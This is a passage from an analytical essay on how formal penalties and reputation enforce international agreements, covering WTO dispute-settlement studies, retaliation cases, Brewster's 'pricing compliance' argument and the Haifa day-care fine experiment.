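Bown (2004), in *On the Economic Success of GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement*, examined whether governments open their markets because they fear retaliation or because a ruling embarrasses them. He studied 174 disputes that began and ended between 1973 and 1998, 121 of them under GATT. In each, he measured how much the accused country's imports of the disputed goods from the complainant grew between the year before the dispute and three years after it ended.

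He measured the threat of retaliation by the share of the accused country's exports that the complainant bought. A customer that takes 30% of a country's exports can do it far more damage than one that takes 1%. He measured stigma by whether there was a ruling against the accused country in a case brought by anyone other than the United States, the EU, Japan or Canada, on the theory that defying a ruling won by a small country looks worst.

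The threat of retaliation mattered in every version of Bown's analysis. In his main results, each extra percentage point of the accused country's exports that a complainant bought was associated with 2.3% to 3.0% more growth in the disputed imports. If one complainant bought ten points more of those exports than another, its sales of the disputed goods would end up roughly a quarter to a third higher. Stigma also appeared to help, but in most versions Bown could not rule out that the effect was zero.

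He concludes that economic incentives decide these disputes, and that legal reforms that don't change those incentives may achieve little. The evidence for the first claim is good, but it does not show that *authorised* retaliation matters. The effect of a complainant's buying power was not clearly different under the WTO than under GATT, which let the accused country veto any authorisation. Much of what governments feared must therefore have been something else, such as tariffs imposed without permission or a hostile partner in the next negotiation. No treaty set out those consequences, so they belong in *R* in the basic rule.

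Bown's method made any effect of stigma hard to detect. If a government settled early to avoid an embarrassing ruling, his data would show no ruling and so no stigma. He also had few measures of domestic politics, and the versions of his model explained 16% to 38% of the variation in import growth.

Bown and Kara Reynolds later studied 152 disputes over imports from the WTO's first 15 years, comparing trade in the first full year of the disputed policy with trade two years after the case closed. Disputed imports grew by 11% on average, over a little more than four years. In 37% of the disputes they did not grow at all, and in 42% they grew no faster than the importing country's economy. Cases that reached a panel ruling were no more likely to be followed by import growth than cases that were settled or dropped.

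They improved on the earlier measure of threat by comparing the goods a complainant could usefully tax with the value of the trade in dispute. When that ratio was one standard deviation higher, their model predicted import growth of 28% instead of 11%, after allowing for the size of both economies. But among the complainants best able to retaliate, extra capacity made no detectable difference. A complainant may need enough capacity to hurt the other country but gain little from having more.

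When a policy hurts every exporter, other countries can join the complainant's case as interested third parties. Imports also recovered more when these third parties supplied a larger share of the market. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised predicted import growth from 11% to 34%. Third parties don't win a right to retaliate, so this looks like peer pressure, though each could also have threatened to bring its own case.

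Neither study can establish how much trade would have recovered if nobody had complained. Davis reports that later researchers disagree. Some found that complainants gained exports, while others found that the answer depends on how broadly one groups the goods. In *Re-questioning the Effects of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Pelc thinks scholars still know remarkably little about whether WTO cases change trade flows.

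### What a court adds

Davis examined whether filing a complaint at the WTO worked better than negotiating outside it, which Bown could not do because he only compared disputes with each other. She used the US government's yearly lists of foreign trade barriers, which describe what has happened to each barrier. She took 328 barriers in nine trading partners from the lists for 1995 to 2004. American officials had filed WTO complaints about 41 of them and tried to negotiate over the other 287. The lists recorded progress on 76% of the barriers that were the subject of complaints and 53% of the others.

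Officials might have taken only certain kinds of case to the WTO, so Davis matched each WTO complaint with similar barriers in the same country that officials had only discussed in talks. Filing a complaint still raised the chance of progress by 28 percentage points, with a margin of error from 11 to 44. She relied on the government's own account of its success and could not directly measure the strength of each legal case, which may have influenced both the decision to file and the result.

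The United States was the complainant in both groups and had the same power to retaliate, so power alone cannot explain the gap. Davis offers several other explanations. Filing a case costs money and uses up goodwill, so it shows which complaints a government is serious about. A ruling puts the loser's reputation at stake. It also helps leaders who would like to comply but face a powerful lobby, because they can present a concession as respect for the rules rather than surrender to a foreign government. However, a WTO complaint is also the first step towards authorised retaliation, and her comparison can't separate the effect of that threat from the effect of the court's authority.

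She also describes research by Kucik and Pelc on how investors react to rulings. After a ruling against Canada's support for solar power, investors marked down solar companies in Canada and also in India, which had a similar policy. No WTO member is legally bound by a ruling against another, but investors had learned from the case what would probably happen if somebody sued India.

If governments react in the same way, each case should prevent others. Davis looked for this effect in the records of 134 countries from 1975 to 2012. When there had been more complaints in the previous ten years, countries filed slightly more new ones under GATT but fewer under the WTO. The ten-year total rose from 140 in 1995 to 243 in 2000, and she estimates that a rise of that size cut a typical member's chance of filing in a given year from about 11% to about 4%.

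Davis takes this as a sign of deterrence, and the details partly support her. Complaints about product standards, where a ruling can clear up real confusion, became less common. Complaints about anti-dumping duties and similar measures, which struggling industries demand from their governments, showed no steady decline. The United States lost several cases over a single method of calculating those duties before it changed its practice. But Davis counted complaints rather than breaches, and complaints can become rarer because governments are breaking the rules less or because fewer of them think a complaint is worth the trouble.

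Sattler and colleagues tested whether rulings end trade disputes by clarifying the law. If they do, disputes about complicated rules should end once a panel has explained them. If governments instead break rules knowingly to please powerful industries, disputes will often continue after a ruling. The researchers sorted disputes from 1995 to 2006 by type of policy and economic sector. They treated tariffs and quotas as simple, most other barriers as complex, and agriculture as the most political sector.

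Rulings did not end the complex disputes. After an adverse ruling, compliance was 84 percentage points less likely in anti-dumping cases than in tariff and quota cases. Compliance was 11 points more likely for advanced manufactured goods than for farm products, and governments complied more readily when the complainant had a larger economy. Sattler, Spilker and Bernauer (2014) conclude in the published version of the study, *Does WTO Dispute Settlement Enforce or Inform?*, that the system is mainly an enforcement device.

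However, "enforcement" in their account includes both retaliation and the damage to a country's reputation when it defies a ruling, and their test does not measure the two effects separately. Their measure of complexity also has a problem, because anti-dumping duties are complicated but also valuable to the industries that ask for them, so politics may be why those disputes drag on.

### The cases that dragged on

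Most governments that lose a WTO dispute comply in the end. Taylor cites estimates of between 83% and 95%, depending on when and how one counts. Members had brought 530 disputes by September 2017, and Taylor finds that retaliation played a real part in only eleven of them. The WTO's table showed about half as many retaliation cases, because it lists each dispute under its latest status and a case that ends in a deal is no longer listed under retaliation. By the end of 2025, members had brought more than 640 disputes.

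| How the dispute ended | Cases in Taylor's study |
|---|---|
| A settlement or change of policy, without the complainant using its right to retaliate | Brazilian and Canadian aircraft subsidies (two cases); American cotton subsidies, meat labels, anti-dumping calculations and a 1916 anti-dumping law |
| Compliance after some retaliation | American tax breaks for exporters; an American law that gave anti-dumping duties to the companies that had asked for them |
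| Long retaliation, then a deal that left the breach in place | European rules on bananas and on hormone-treated beef |
| No resolution | American restrictions on online gambling |

The tax case is the strongest example of retaliation working. Arbitrators allowed the EU to retaliate against $4 billion of American exports a year, under the separate rules for subsidies. In March 2004 the EU imposed an extra 5% duty on a range of goods, which it raised by one percentage point every month. Congress repealed the tax break that October. In the beef case, by contrast, the EU kept its ban through ten years of American and Canadian retaliation, and Taylor finds no evidence that the sanctions affected its decisions.

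These eleven cases alone are a poor basis for judging retaliation because they leave out threats that worked without it. In cases that reach this stage, a government has already decided that its policy is worth keeping even if it faces retaliation. These cases also involve the governments best able to withstand it. The United States was the accused party in seven of the eleven and the EU in two.

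Michelle Limenta argues in her book *WTO Retaliation* (2017) that the effectiveness of retaliation can be judged only against its purpose. In the beef case, ten years of duties failed to bring about compliance, but they did restore the balance between the two countries while the breach lasted. The equivalence rule is much better suited to restoring balance than to securing compliance, since a penalty equal to the harm a policy does will change a government's mind only when the policy is worth less to that government than the harm.

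Two more large awards have followed, both over subsidies to aircraft makers. In 2019 arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $7.5 billion of European exports a year because of subsidies to Airbus, and in 2020 they allowed the EU to retaliate against $4 billion of American exports because of subsidies to Boeing. Both sides imposed tariffs, then agreed in 2021 to suspend them for five years without settling the dispute over subsidies.

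### Small winners

The unresolved case in the table is between the United States and Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with about 100,000 people. Antigua proved that American restrictions on online gambling broke WTO rules, and arbitrators capped its retaliation at $21 million a year, but it has never retaliated. Ecuador won permission to retaliate against $201.6 million of European trade in the banana dispute and did not do so either.

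Bown's explanation is that when a large country taxes imports, foreign sellers cut their prices to keep its business, so the tax hurts them and can leave the large country better off. A small country buys too little to affect the price, so its tariff makes imports more expensive for its own people and barely affects the exporter, which can sell elsewhere. An Antiguan tariff on American food and machinery would therefore have hurt mainly Antiguans.

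The arbitrators therefore let Antigua suspend American copyrights and other intellectual property rights instead, which in theory would have cost Antigua less. Bown and Reynolds noted in 2017 that countries had so far retaliated only with tariffs, partly because the alternatives are hard to put into practice. Mexico once proposed letting a small country that won a dispute sell its right to retaliate to a bigger one, but WTO members never adopted the idea.

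However, weak complainants do sometimes gain from disputes. In Bown and Reynolds's data, disputed imports grew by 28% on average when the complainant was a developing country and shrank slightly when it was a rich one. The gap between these averages could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for imports growing in 73% of the developing countries' cases and only 55% of the rich countries' cases. Developing countries may bring only their surest cases, though, and the group includes Brazil and India, which are not small.

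### Doing without retaliation

In 2012 the trade lawyer Claus Zimmermann argued for giving up retaliation and relying on stronger informal remedies alone. Much in the record supports him. Retaliation restricts trade, although it is meant to open it. It harms bystanders, such as European handbag makers who had no part in the dispute over bananas, and it is nearly useless to a small country like Antigua. A bad reputation, by contrast, harms only the government that earned it, and a small country can embarrass a large one without taxing its own people through tariffs.

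The WTO's informal remedies would need a lot of strengthening. Members discuss unfinished cases at monthly meetings, where the losing government has to report on its progress. According to Taylor, these reports often contain no information about any plan to comply, and the members do not follow up collectively. Complainants can criticise the loser at the meetings, but nobody compiles a record that would show outsiders which governments keep their word. Bown's results for stigma may be weak partly because the WTO has done so little to create any.

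Events since 2019 have roughly tested Zimmermann's proposal, though nobody designed the test. The Appellate Body should have seven judges and needs three to hear a case. Successive American administrations accused it of exceeding its powers and blocked new appointments, and since December 2019 it has had too few judges to function. If a government loses before a panel and appeals, the appeal can't be heard. Members can't adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, and they can't authorise retaliation without an adopted ruling, so the losing government has in effect regained the veto it had under GATT.

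Governments have used that veto more than twenty times. Indonesia did so in December 2022 after losing to the EU over its ban on nickel ore exports, and the United States did so the next month after panels ruled against its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. New complaints fell from 39 in 2018 to between five and ten a year from 2020 to 2024. This is much more likely to be because governments saw less point in suing than because deterrence grew stronger, the explanation Davis's reasoning might suggest. That is a reason to be cautious about her earlier figures too.

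In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil, Canada and others set up a substitute for the WTO's appeals court, promising to accept arbitration whenever one of them appealed against another. Joining is voluntary, and the United States has stayed out. The EU also changed its law in 2021 so that it could retaliate without WTO permission against a country that blocked a ruling by appealing. After losing the formal penalty, the governments most attached to the rules tried to rebuild it rather than rely on reputation.

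The hardest test for retaliation came in 2025, when the United States raised tariffs on nearly all its trading partners, often far above the limits it had promised to respect. Few retaliated. The EU prepared duties on €93 billion of American goods but shelved them after a deal that summer. Canada retaliated, then withdrew most of its new tariffs in September. China matched each American increase until its rate reached 125% and the American rate 145%, and it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In May both governments cut their rates by 115 percentage points. As in Bown's data, the outcome depended on how much a country could hurt its trading partner, whether or not anyone had authorised the retaliation.

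A domestic court did more to limit the tariffs than the WTO could. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of them did not allow the president to impose tariffs, and the administration turned to other laws. The ruling was based on what Congress had authorised, not on America's promises to other countries.

But most other governments did not follow the American example and kept their tariff promises to each other, even though a determined violator could have escaped any authorised penalty. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, said in August 2025 that about 72% of world trade still took place on the organisation's standard terms, down from around 80%. Reputation may explain some of that restraint, and so may self-interest, because a tariff raises prices in the country that imposes it.

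We can't tell from these events what effect the loss of the Appellate Body had by itself. The United States had already imposed its steel tariffs, and heavy duties on Chinese goods, in 2018, when the Appellate Body was still hearing appeals. American hostility to the trade system led to both the tariffs and the empty seats on the Appellate Body. The pandemic, the war in Ukraine and US-China rivalry also pushed governments towards protection in the same years. Even a working Appellate Body could have offered America's partners only equivalent retaliation, years later, and the United States had kept raising its tariffs even when China retaliated within days.

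## Can a formal penalty make breaking a rule more acceptable?

A government that loses a WTO case can keep its unlawful policy if it is willing to bear retaliation equal to the harm, and for some policies this is worthwhile. In *Pricing Compliance*, Brewster argues that this kind of penalty can backfire by persuading other governments that a country that accepts the retaliation has done nothing very wrong. The country may then lose less goodwill than it would have under a treaty with no penalty.

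Most international lawyers expect a formal penalty to make breaking a rule less acceptable. Guzman writes in *Design of International Agreements* that dispute procedures identify and publicise violations, so a treaty without them is a less credible promise. On this view, a tribunal increases *R*, the informal loss, because its ruling settles whether a breach took place and more people hear about it. Brewster accepts that this can happen, but her objection concerns the remedy that follows the ruling.

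### Breaking the rule and refusing to pay

Brewster distinguishes two words that lawyers often use interchangeably. A *breach* departs from a treaty's substantive rules, such as a limit on tariffs. A *violation* defies the treaty's procedures for settling disputes and paying remedies. The EU's ban on hormone-treated beef was a breach, but the EU argued its case before the WTO and accepted the retaliation, so it committed no violation. An AI developer that skipped a legally required test would be in breach. If it then ignored a court order to pay the fine, it would also be in violation.

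Paying the remedy does little for a state's reputation if other governments care about whether it broke the substantive rules. But if they care mainly about whether it attends each hearing and pays what it owes, the state can break those rules repeatedly and stay in good standing.

### Telling a price from a deterrent penalty

According to Brewster, whether a penalty reduces informal costs depends on whether the audience sees it as a price. Her argument would be true by definition if she defined a price as "a penalty that reduces informal costs", so she borrows a test from Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) that is based only on the penalty itself.

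A *price* depends on the harm done. If each tonne of a factory's pollution does $50 of damage and the factory pays $50 a tonne, it will keep polluting as long as each tonne is worth more than $50 to it. A *deterrent penalty*, which Cooter calls a sanction, is meant to stop the conduct altogether. It can exceed the harm, grows as the breach continues, and is higher for deliberate breaches. According to a summary of Cooter's article by Living Economics, a teaching site, a deterrent penalty also makes a person's costs jump at the line between lawful and unlawful conduct, which a price does not.

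By this test, WTO retaliation is a price. Arbitrators base it on lost trade, ignore the offending government's intentions, and do not increase it if that government continues to break the rules. The European duties in the American tax case were a partial exception because they rose every month, but they came under the separate rules for subsidies.

Brewster calls the test a rough guide. An American who injures someone through negligence normally pays only for the harm, which makes the payment a price in Cooter's sense, yet few people think that paying entitles a careless driver to run someone over. She therefore wants to check the test against the audience's reaction when that can be observed.

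### How paying protects a reputation

Brewster describes two ways a remedy can reduce the reputational loss from a breach. One depends on what the audience believes the parties agreed to. Negotiators who set compensation equal to the harm must have known that some breaches would be worth more than that to the government committing them, and they chose not to prevent those breaches. Observers may conclude that the treaty lets each government either comply or pay compensation. The philosopher Michael Sandel made a similar objection to tradable pollution permits in 1997. He argued that a community condemns pollution when it fines a polluter, whereas a fee makes pollution one more business expense.

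American lawyers have had the same argument about private contracts. A company that breaks a contract normally owes the other side enough money to leave it as well off as if the contract had been kept, and nothing extra for bad faith. Brewster reports that Steven Shavell sees nothing immoral in breaking a contract on those terms, because the people who write contracts cannot foresee every event. Seana Shiffrin thinks such weak remedies undermine the culture of keeping promises. Charles Fried thinks a promise is morally binding whatever a court awards. If most people agreed with Fried, a low penalty would not change their opinion of a promise-breaker, and this first route would matter little.

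A formal penalty can also make a breach more acceptable by letting a state show that it still wants to cooperate. No world government can force a state to accept retaliation quietly or pay compensation, so a state that does either has chosen to. Brewster illustrates this with a well-known model of medieval trade by Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast. In the model, an official called the law merchant keeps a list of traders who have not paid judgments against them, and merchants consult the list before dealing with a stranger. Milgrom, North and Weingast saw this system as a way to deter cheating, but Brewster points out that a trader who cheated, lost in court and paid up would not be on the list. Historians doubt that any such official existed, so the model illustrates her logic but isn't evidence for it.

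In Tingley and Tomz's experiment, an apology softened foreign criticism. This gives some indirect support to this second route, although apologizing is different from paying a penalty.

The second route should be much weaker inside a country. A company that pays a fine because a court could otherwise seize its assets shows nothing about its attitude, as Brewster herself observes. If California fined an AI developer, payment alone should therefore do little to restore trust. The fine could still reduce the informal penalties for the breach through the first route, if customers and staff came to see it as the proper charge for skipping a test.

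### When a small penalty is worse than none

If Brewster is right, adding a small penalty can make the total loss from a breach, *pF* + *R*, smaller than *R* was on its own. For example, a party might gain 8 from a breach and, with no formal penalty, lose 10 in goodwill. If legislators add a penalty that the party is certain to pay, and the audience treats it as a price, the informal loss might fall to 4. The party would then benefit from the breach if the penalty were less than 4.

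| Formal penalty (*F*) | Informal loss (*R*) | Total cost of a breach | Does the party comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | No |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | Yes |

Any penalty below 4 would lead this party to break a promise it used to keep. Between 4 and 6 it would comply, but the total loss from a breach would still be no higher than the original 10, so a party with more to gain from a breach might not comply. Only a penalty above 6 deters more than goodwill did on its own. If the party had a 50% chance of paying, legislators would have to double these figures, to 8 and 12.

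A penalty of 3 also changes the behaviour only of parties that would gain more than 7 and up to 10 from breaking the rule. Reputation alone had been just strong enough to make them comply, and they stop complying once the penalty is introduced. Parties that would gain 7 or less comply either way, and those that would gain more than 10 break the rule either way.

Brewster argues only that a remedy *can* reduce the reputational loss compared with a treaty that has none, which is a narrower claim than her article's title might suggest. She does not say that it always will or that the loss disappears. She expects a deterrent penalty to have the opposite effect. If the audience took the penalty of 9 as a sign that the rule was serious, *R* might stay at 10 or rise to 12, and the total loss from a breach would be 19 or 21. She does not estimate how far *R* moves in either direction, and the result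 of the example depends on that number.

### Three breaches that ended in payment

Brewster looks for evidence in three WTO disputes in which the loser kept its policy and gave the winner something else.

The first is the dispute over beef. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the EU's ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, largely because the EU lacked scientific evidence of a danger to health. The EU kept the ban, which is still in place, and the WTO authorised retaliation of $116.8 million a year for the United States and C$11.3 million for Canada. In deals reached in 2009 and 2011, the EU offered both countries more duty-free access for beef produced without hormones. The duty-free quota grew to about 45,000 tonnes in 2012, but it was open to other suppliers, who took a growing share. After American ranchers complained, a 2019 deal set aside 35,000 tonnes for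 the United States, to be phased in over seven years.

In the second case, a WTO panel found in 2000 that American law broke the rules on copyright by letting many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying royalties. Arbitrators put Europe's loss at about €1.2 million a year. The United States agreed to pay $3.3 million to cover three years and has paid nothing since 2004, although Congress has never changed the law. The EU was still raising the case at the WTO's regular meetings in the 2020s.

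In the third and largest dispute, Brazil successfully challenged American cotton subsidies. In 2009 arbitrators set a formula that allowed Brazil to retaliate against $294.7 million of trade that year. The United States instead agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year not to retaliate, and kept subsidising its farmers. That arrangement was still in force when Brewster wrote. The payments stopped in late 2013, and Brazil again threatened to retaliate. In October 2014 the United States paid a final $300 million and tightened the terms of its export credit guarantees. In return, Brazil dropped the case and promised not to challenge American cotton support while the new farm law lasted.

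### Why nobody else sued

Brewster is most interested in what other countries did after these disputes. Five governments had joined the music case as third parties, seventeen had joined the cotton case, and Australia and New Zealand had joined the beef case. The deals that followed didn't bind any of them, and each could have brought its own complaint about a policy that WTO judges had already ruled against, but none had done so by the time she wrote.

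She argues that if governments saw WTO remedies as punishment for wrongdoing, a ruling should encourage other governments to condemn the loser and become wary of dealing with it, and this pressure should grow as the breach continues. She takes their silence as a sign that they thought the loser owed nothing more. She acknowledges that this doesn't prove her case, since a government may lose goodwill without anyone saying so publicly.

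But the silence has other good explanations. In the music case, too little money was at stake. A third party that lost a tenth as much as the whole EU would have been suing over about €120,000 a year, which could easily be less than its legal costs.

In the beef case, the other exporters benefited from the settlement. Schwartz and Sykes (2002), in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System*, explain that under the WTO's most-favoured-nation principle, a trade concession to one member must extend to all. Australia could sell hormone-free beef under the quota the Americans had negotiated, so it had little reason to sue. The same principle encourages governments to wait for another member to sue. If Brazil had forced the United States to end its cotton subsidies, every cotton exporter would have gained, but only Brazil would have paid for the lawsuit.

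Weakness probably explains why other cotton exporters stayed out of court after Brazil had settled for cash. Free-riding cannot be the reason, because the cash went only to Brazil. Benin and Chad, both third parties, had too little trade to retaliate effectively, like Antigua. But they had campaigned with Burkina Faso and Mali in WTO negotiations since 2003 for an end to cotton subsidies. The EU, another third party, had its own reason for restraint, since it subsidises cotton growers in Greece and Spain.

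The WTO's ban on unauthorised retaliation also rules out some of the reactions that Brewster looks for. She describes a 2005 case in which the EU had subsidised its shipbuilders in response to what it saw as unlawful Korean support. The subsidy would otherwise have been legal, but a WTO panel ruled against the EU because it was using the subsidy to enforce trade rules on its own.

The beef dispute shows how much difference this ban can make. In 1989, when GATT was still in force, the United States imposed 100% duties on roughly $100 million a year of European goods over the same hormone policy. It did so without permission and kept the duties until 1996. Three years later the WTO authorised retaliation of a similar size. This is displacement, since a formal penalty replaced an informal one, but it did not require anyone to think better of Europe, because the rules had changed what the United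 States was allowed to do.

The later history of the music case fits poorly with Brewster's argument. If paying protects a state's reputation, that reputation should suffer when the state stops paying and continues the breach. The United States did this after 2004, and the main consequence was that the EU complained repeatedly at meetings. The small sums involved explain this mild response better than a belief that the Americans had paid for their breach. When payments stopped in the cotton case, where far more money was at stake, Brazil soon threatened to retaliate.

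These three disputes are also unusual, since most governments that lose a WTO case eventually comply. If governments saw the rules as a choice between obeying and paying, more of them would presumably pay.

Foreign investment gives Brewster somewhat better evidence, because she can compare how governments treat a state that pays with how they treat one that refuses. Under most investment treaties, a government may seize a foreign company's property for a public purpose if it pays full compensation. The company's home government usually stays out of such disputes. Brewster argues that the treaties were meant to keep it out, since these disputes had once led to long diplomatic quarrels and even threats of force. But when Argentina refused to pay awards to American investors, the United States voted against new loans to it and in 2012 suspended its trade benefits. Argentina settled several of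 the awards the following year.

Investors are less forgiving than governments. Brewster cites research by Todd Allee and Clint Peinhardt, who found that foreign investment falls after an investor brings a claim against a country. Investors may be punishing the country for breaking a promise, or they may have learned that it is riskier than they thought. Either way, paying compensation does not restore the lost investment, so a government that cares about both investors and other governments cannot treat compensation as the full consequence of a breach.

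Brewster also suggests how to improve the evidence. Researchers often ask people whether they would support a policy that breaks international law, without mentioning that the treaty provides for compensation. She thinks this omission may exaggerate the damage to a government's reputation. An experiment could tell a random half of the participants that the government had paid full compensation. Any difference in approval between the two groups would measure the effect she describes much more directly than the silence of cotton exporters does.

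### Must a losing government comply?

Brewster's first route depends on what governments think they agreed to, and trade lawyers have never settled whether a WTO member that accepts retaliation has met its obligations. Schwartz and Sykes say it has. They treat the WTO as a contract between politicians, who measure gains and losses in political support. If keeping a promise would lose one government 100 units of support and gain its partner only 60, both can do better than strict compliance. The first government breaks the promise, and the partner withdraws concessions worth 60 to restore its own position. The first government is still 40 better off than if it had complied. Economists call this an *efficient breach*. A penalty of 120 would have prevented the breach, and the gain of 40 would have been lost.

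The two governments could also reach this result by bargaining, if the first had to buy its partner's permission. Schwartz and Sykes argue that this would not work at the WTO, which had 144 members when they wrote. Dozens of countries might have to agree, and each could hold out for a larger share of the gain, a problem that a fixed charge avoids.

They also reverse the usual account of why the WTO introduced formal penalties. Under GATT, they argue, governments mostly kept their promises because of domestic politics, concern for their reputations and the threat of unauthorised retaliation. Domestic pressure to break a promise often weakened over time, because an industry that had lost its protection shrank and had less money and fewer workers to lobby with. But unauthorised retaliation became so severe towards the end of the GATT era that it prevented efficient breaches too. In their view,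 governments created the WTO's penalties to reduce the punishment for breaking a rule, and the main innovation was to have arbitrators limit the amount of retaliation.

Jackson (2004), in *International Law Status of WTO Dispute Settlement Reports*, argues that a government that loses a WTO dispute has a legal duty to change its policy, even if it provides compensation or faces retaliation in the meantime. He concedes that the WTO treaty doesn't state this duty plainly, unlike the United Nations Charter, in which members promise to comply with decisions of the International Court of Justice. But he finds more than a dozen clauses that point towards such a duty. Under the dispute rules, compensation and retaliation are "temporary", neither is preferred to full compliance, and each case stays under review until the members involved have resolved it.

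The most persuasive clause Jackson cites covers an unusual type of case, in which a government's policy harms another member without breaking any rule. Under the treaty, the government then has "no obligation to withdraw the measure". Jackson asks why the drafters would have written that if no government ever had such an obligation.

In reply to some of the other clauses, Schwartz and Sykes argue that stating a preference for compliance does not make it compulsory, and that a court may keep monitoring a case simply because the right payment can change, as it does with child support. Their broadest argument is that members who wanted compliance would have chosen a heavier penalty. But governments often agree on weak penalties because they cannot agree on strong ones, so a low penalty is poor evidence that they did not want compliance.

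Jackson also rejects the comparison with private contracts. A company harmed by a breach of contract receives the damages itself, but when a government breaks a trade rule, the harm falls mostly on foreign exporters and their workers, while the remedy goes to their government, which may have other priorities. Letting governments buy their way out of the rules would also favour rich countries, although smaller members had hoped the new system would protect them from larger ones.

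Jackson has the better reading of the treaty, but Schwartz and Sykes describe more accurately what a determined government can get away with. Brewster's argument holds whichever side is right. If experts can reasonably disagree about whether paying is enough, some of the audience will believe that it is, and a breach will do less damage to the government's reputation with them. Pascal Lamy, then the EU's trade commissioner, said in 2000 that as long as "you pay the penalties, you can go on as you are". He was not a neutral witness, since the EU was then facing retaliation over bananas and beef.

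### Low penalties by choice and by accident

Negotiators may want to let governments break a commitment by accepting a formal penalty, because governments will promise more if they know they can escape a promise in hard times. Brewster quotes the trade lawyer Kenneth Dam, who thought it better for governments to make 100 commitments and withdraw ten than to make only 50 and keep them all.

It is harder to show that the WTO's members planned it this way. *Not So Member-Driven After All* (Vidigal, 2025) challenges the idea that member governments mainly drove the development of WTO dispute settlement. If they did not, the low penalty is weaker evidence of what they had agreed to tolerate.

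Brewster worries more about negotiators who want everyone to obey a rule but can agree only on a small penalty, perhaps hoping to increase it later. Her main example is the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. A country that missed its emissions target for one period had to make up the shortfall in the next, plus 30%. Since countries could already buy emissions credits from each other, she thinks observers would see this as a high-interest loan and would not think much worse of the country. Canada was far above its target, but its case did not test her prediction because it announced in 2011 that it would leave the protocol.

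Her other example is the European Court of Human Rights. By 2012 the court had issued more than 210 judgments holding Russia responsible for grave abuses in Chechnya. Russia paid the victims the compensation the court had ordered but failed to investigate the crimes properly. It remained a member of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the court, until the Council expelled it in 2022 for invading Ukraine. Brewster suggests that a court that cannot impose a deterrent penalty might damage a government's reputation more by condemning it and awarding no money, because the government could not then clear its name by paying. However, the victims would get nothing, and her evidence does not show that Russia would have behaved better.

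In such cases, Brewster advises negotiators either to set the penalty high enough to make up for the lost reputational deterrent or to consider having no penalty at all. The second option makes sense only when reputation was already the main deterrent. If a breach would do little harm to a government's reputation, even a modest penalty adds more deterrence than it can displace.

### When courts replace trust

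Before Brewster, Robert Scott and Paul Stephan made a stronger claim. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, they draw on studies of individual contracts to suggest that too much outside enforcement can weaken the parties' own efforts to enforce a deal. According to Brewster, they are concerned with courts that private individuals can use and that can enforce their own orders. Once such a court exists, the parties rely on it and put less effort into their relationship, whatever the size of the penalty.

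Scott and Stephan base their argument on the difference between what a partner can see and what it can prove. Engineers at a rival AI company might recognise a safety test as a sham from a few details in the published results, yet be unable to prove it to a judge. Their company could still act on that knowledge through informal enforcement, which doesn't require lawyers. Scott and Stephan accept that formal enforcement is necessary when partners cannot easily detect cheating, or when one side has to spend heavily before the other delivers. Cheating is hard to detect in much of AI safety, since outsiders rarely see how a company tests its models.

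Brewster thinks they are right about displacement but wrong about how far it extends. She argues that it can happen under any treaty with a formal remedy, including the WTO, where only governments can sue and no court can enforce its own orders. But she also argues that a powerful court need not weaken reputation if it imposes deterrent penalties, because these can strengthen the audience's belief that the rule is binding. She is less confident that such penalties would preserve reciprocity, the habit of answering good conduct with good conduct.

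Their disagreement matters most for heavy penalties. If Scott and Stephan are right, even a large fine weakens informal enforcement, so a legislature must set it high enough to deter violations by itself. If Brewster is right, a large fine can gain the audience's support, and only a small one has to make up for the informal enforcement it weakens. Both arguments rely heavily on experiments with ordinary people, including parents who collected their children late from day care and volunteers who made contracts in a laboratory.

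## What do experiments and models say about adding a penalty?

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998 to see whether a fine would make parents more punctual. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, but parents often came late, and a teacher had to wait with the child.

For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then posted a notice that anyone more than ten minutes late would owe 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child. The fine was small but noticeable, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres removed the fine after twelve weeks.

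| Average late pick-ups per centre each week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that tried the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never did | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups rose in all six centres, roughly doubled on average, and stayed high after the fine ended. Even then, parents collected about nine in ten children on time, so most families kept following the rule.

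### Why the parents came later

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and concede that they cannot tell from their data which is right. One is that the fine gave parents information. The contract set a closing time but no consequence for missing it, so parents might have feared that being late too often would lead to something drastic, such as losing their child's place. The 10-shekel fine would have shown them that the owner was lenient, and removing it would not have brought the fear back.

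The other explanation is that parents may have seen the teacher's patience as a favour, to use sparingly out of politeness, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. This does not by itself explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, so Gneezy and Rustichini add another rule of thumb, "once a commodity, always a commodity".

These explanations lead to different advice. If parents were reacting to information, the mistake was showing them that the worst outcome was mild, and a notice threatening repeat offenders with expulsion might have worked. If the fine turned a favour into a purchase, the wording and purpose of the payment matter as well as its size.

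Brewster's argument about treaties concerns what onlookers think of a rule-breaker who pays, which neither explanation quite addresses. The day-care study measured what parents did, and nobody asked teachers or other families whether they thought better of a parent who had paid. Guilt also affects people rather than organisations, so it can restrain a company only through the staff who make its decisions.

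The setting was also unusual in that the offence was minor and the centres always noticed it. Gneezy and Rustichini expected a large enough fine to work. They pointed to American day-care centres that announce a steep charge at the start of the year and increase it the longer a parent is late. They had casually observed that few parents at these centres were late.

Econlib quotes the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who used the study as an example of an appealing result that behavioural economists had accepted too easily. One weakness is that the data are weekly totals for each centre, so they can't show whether more parents started coming late or the same few came late more often.

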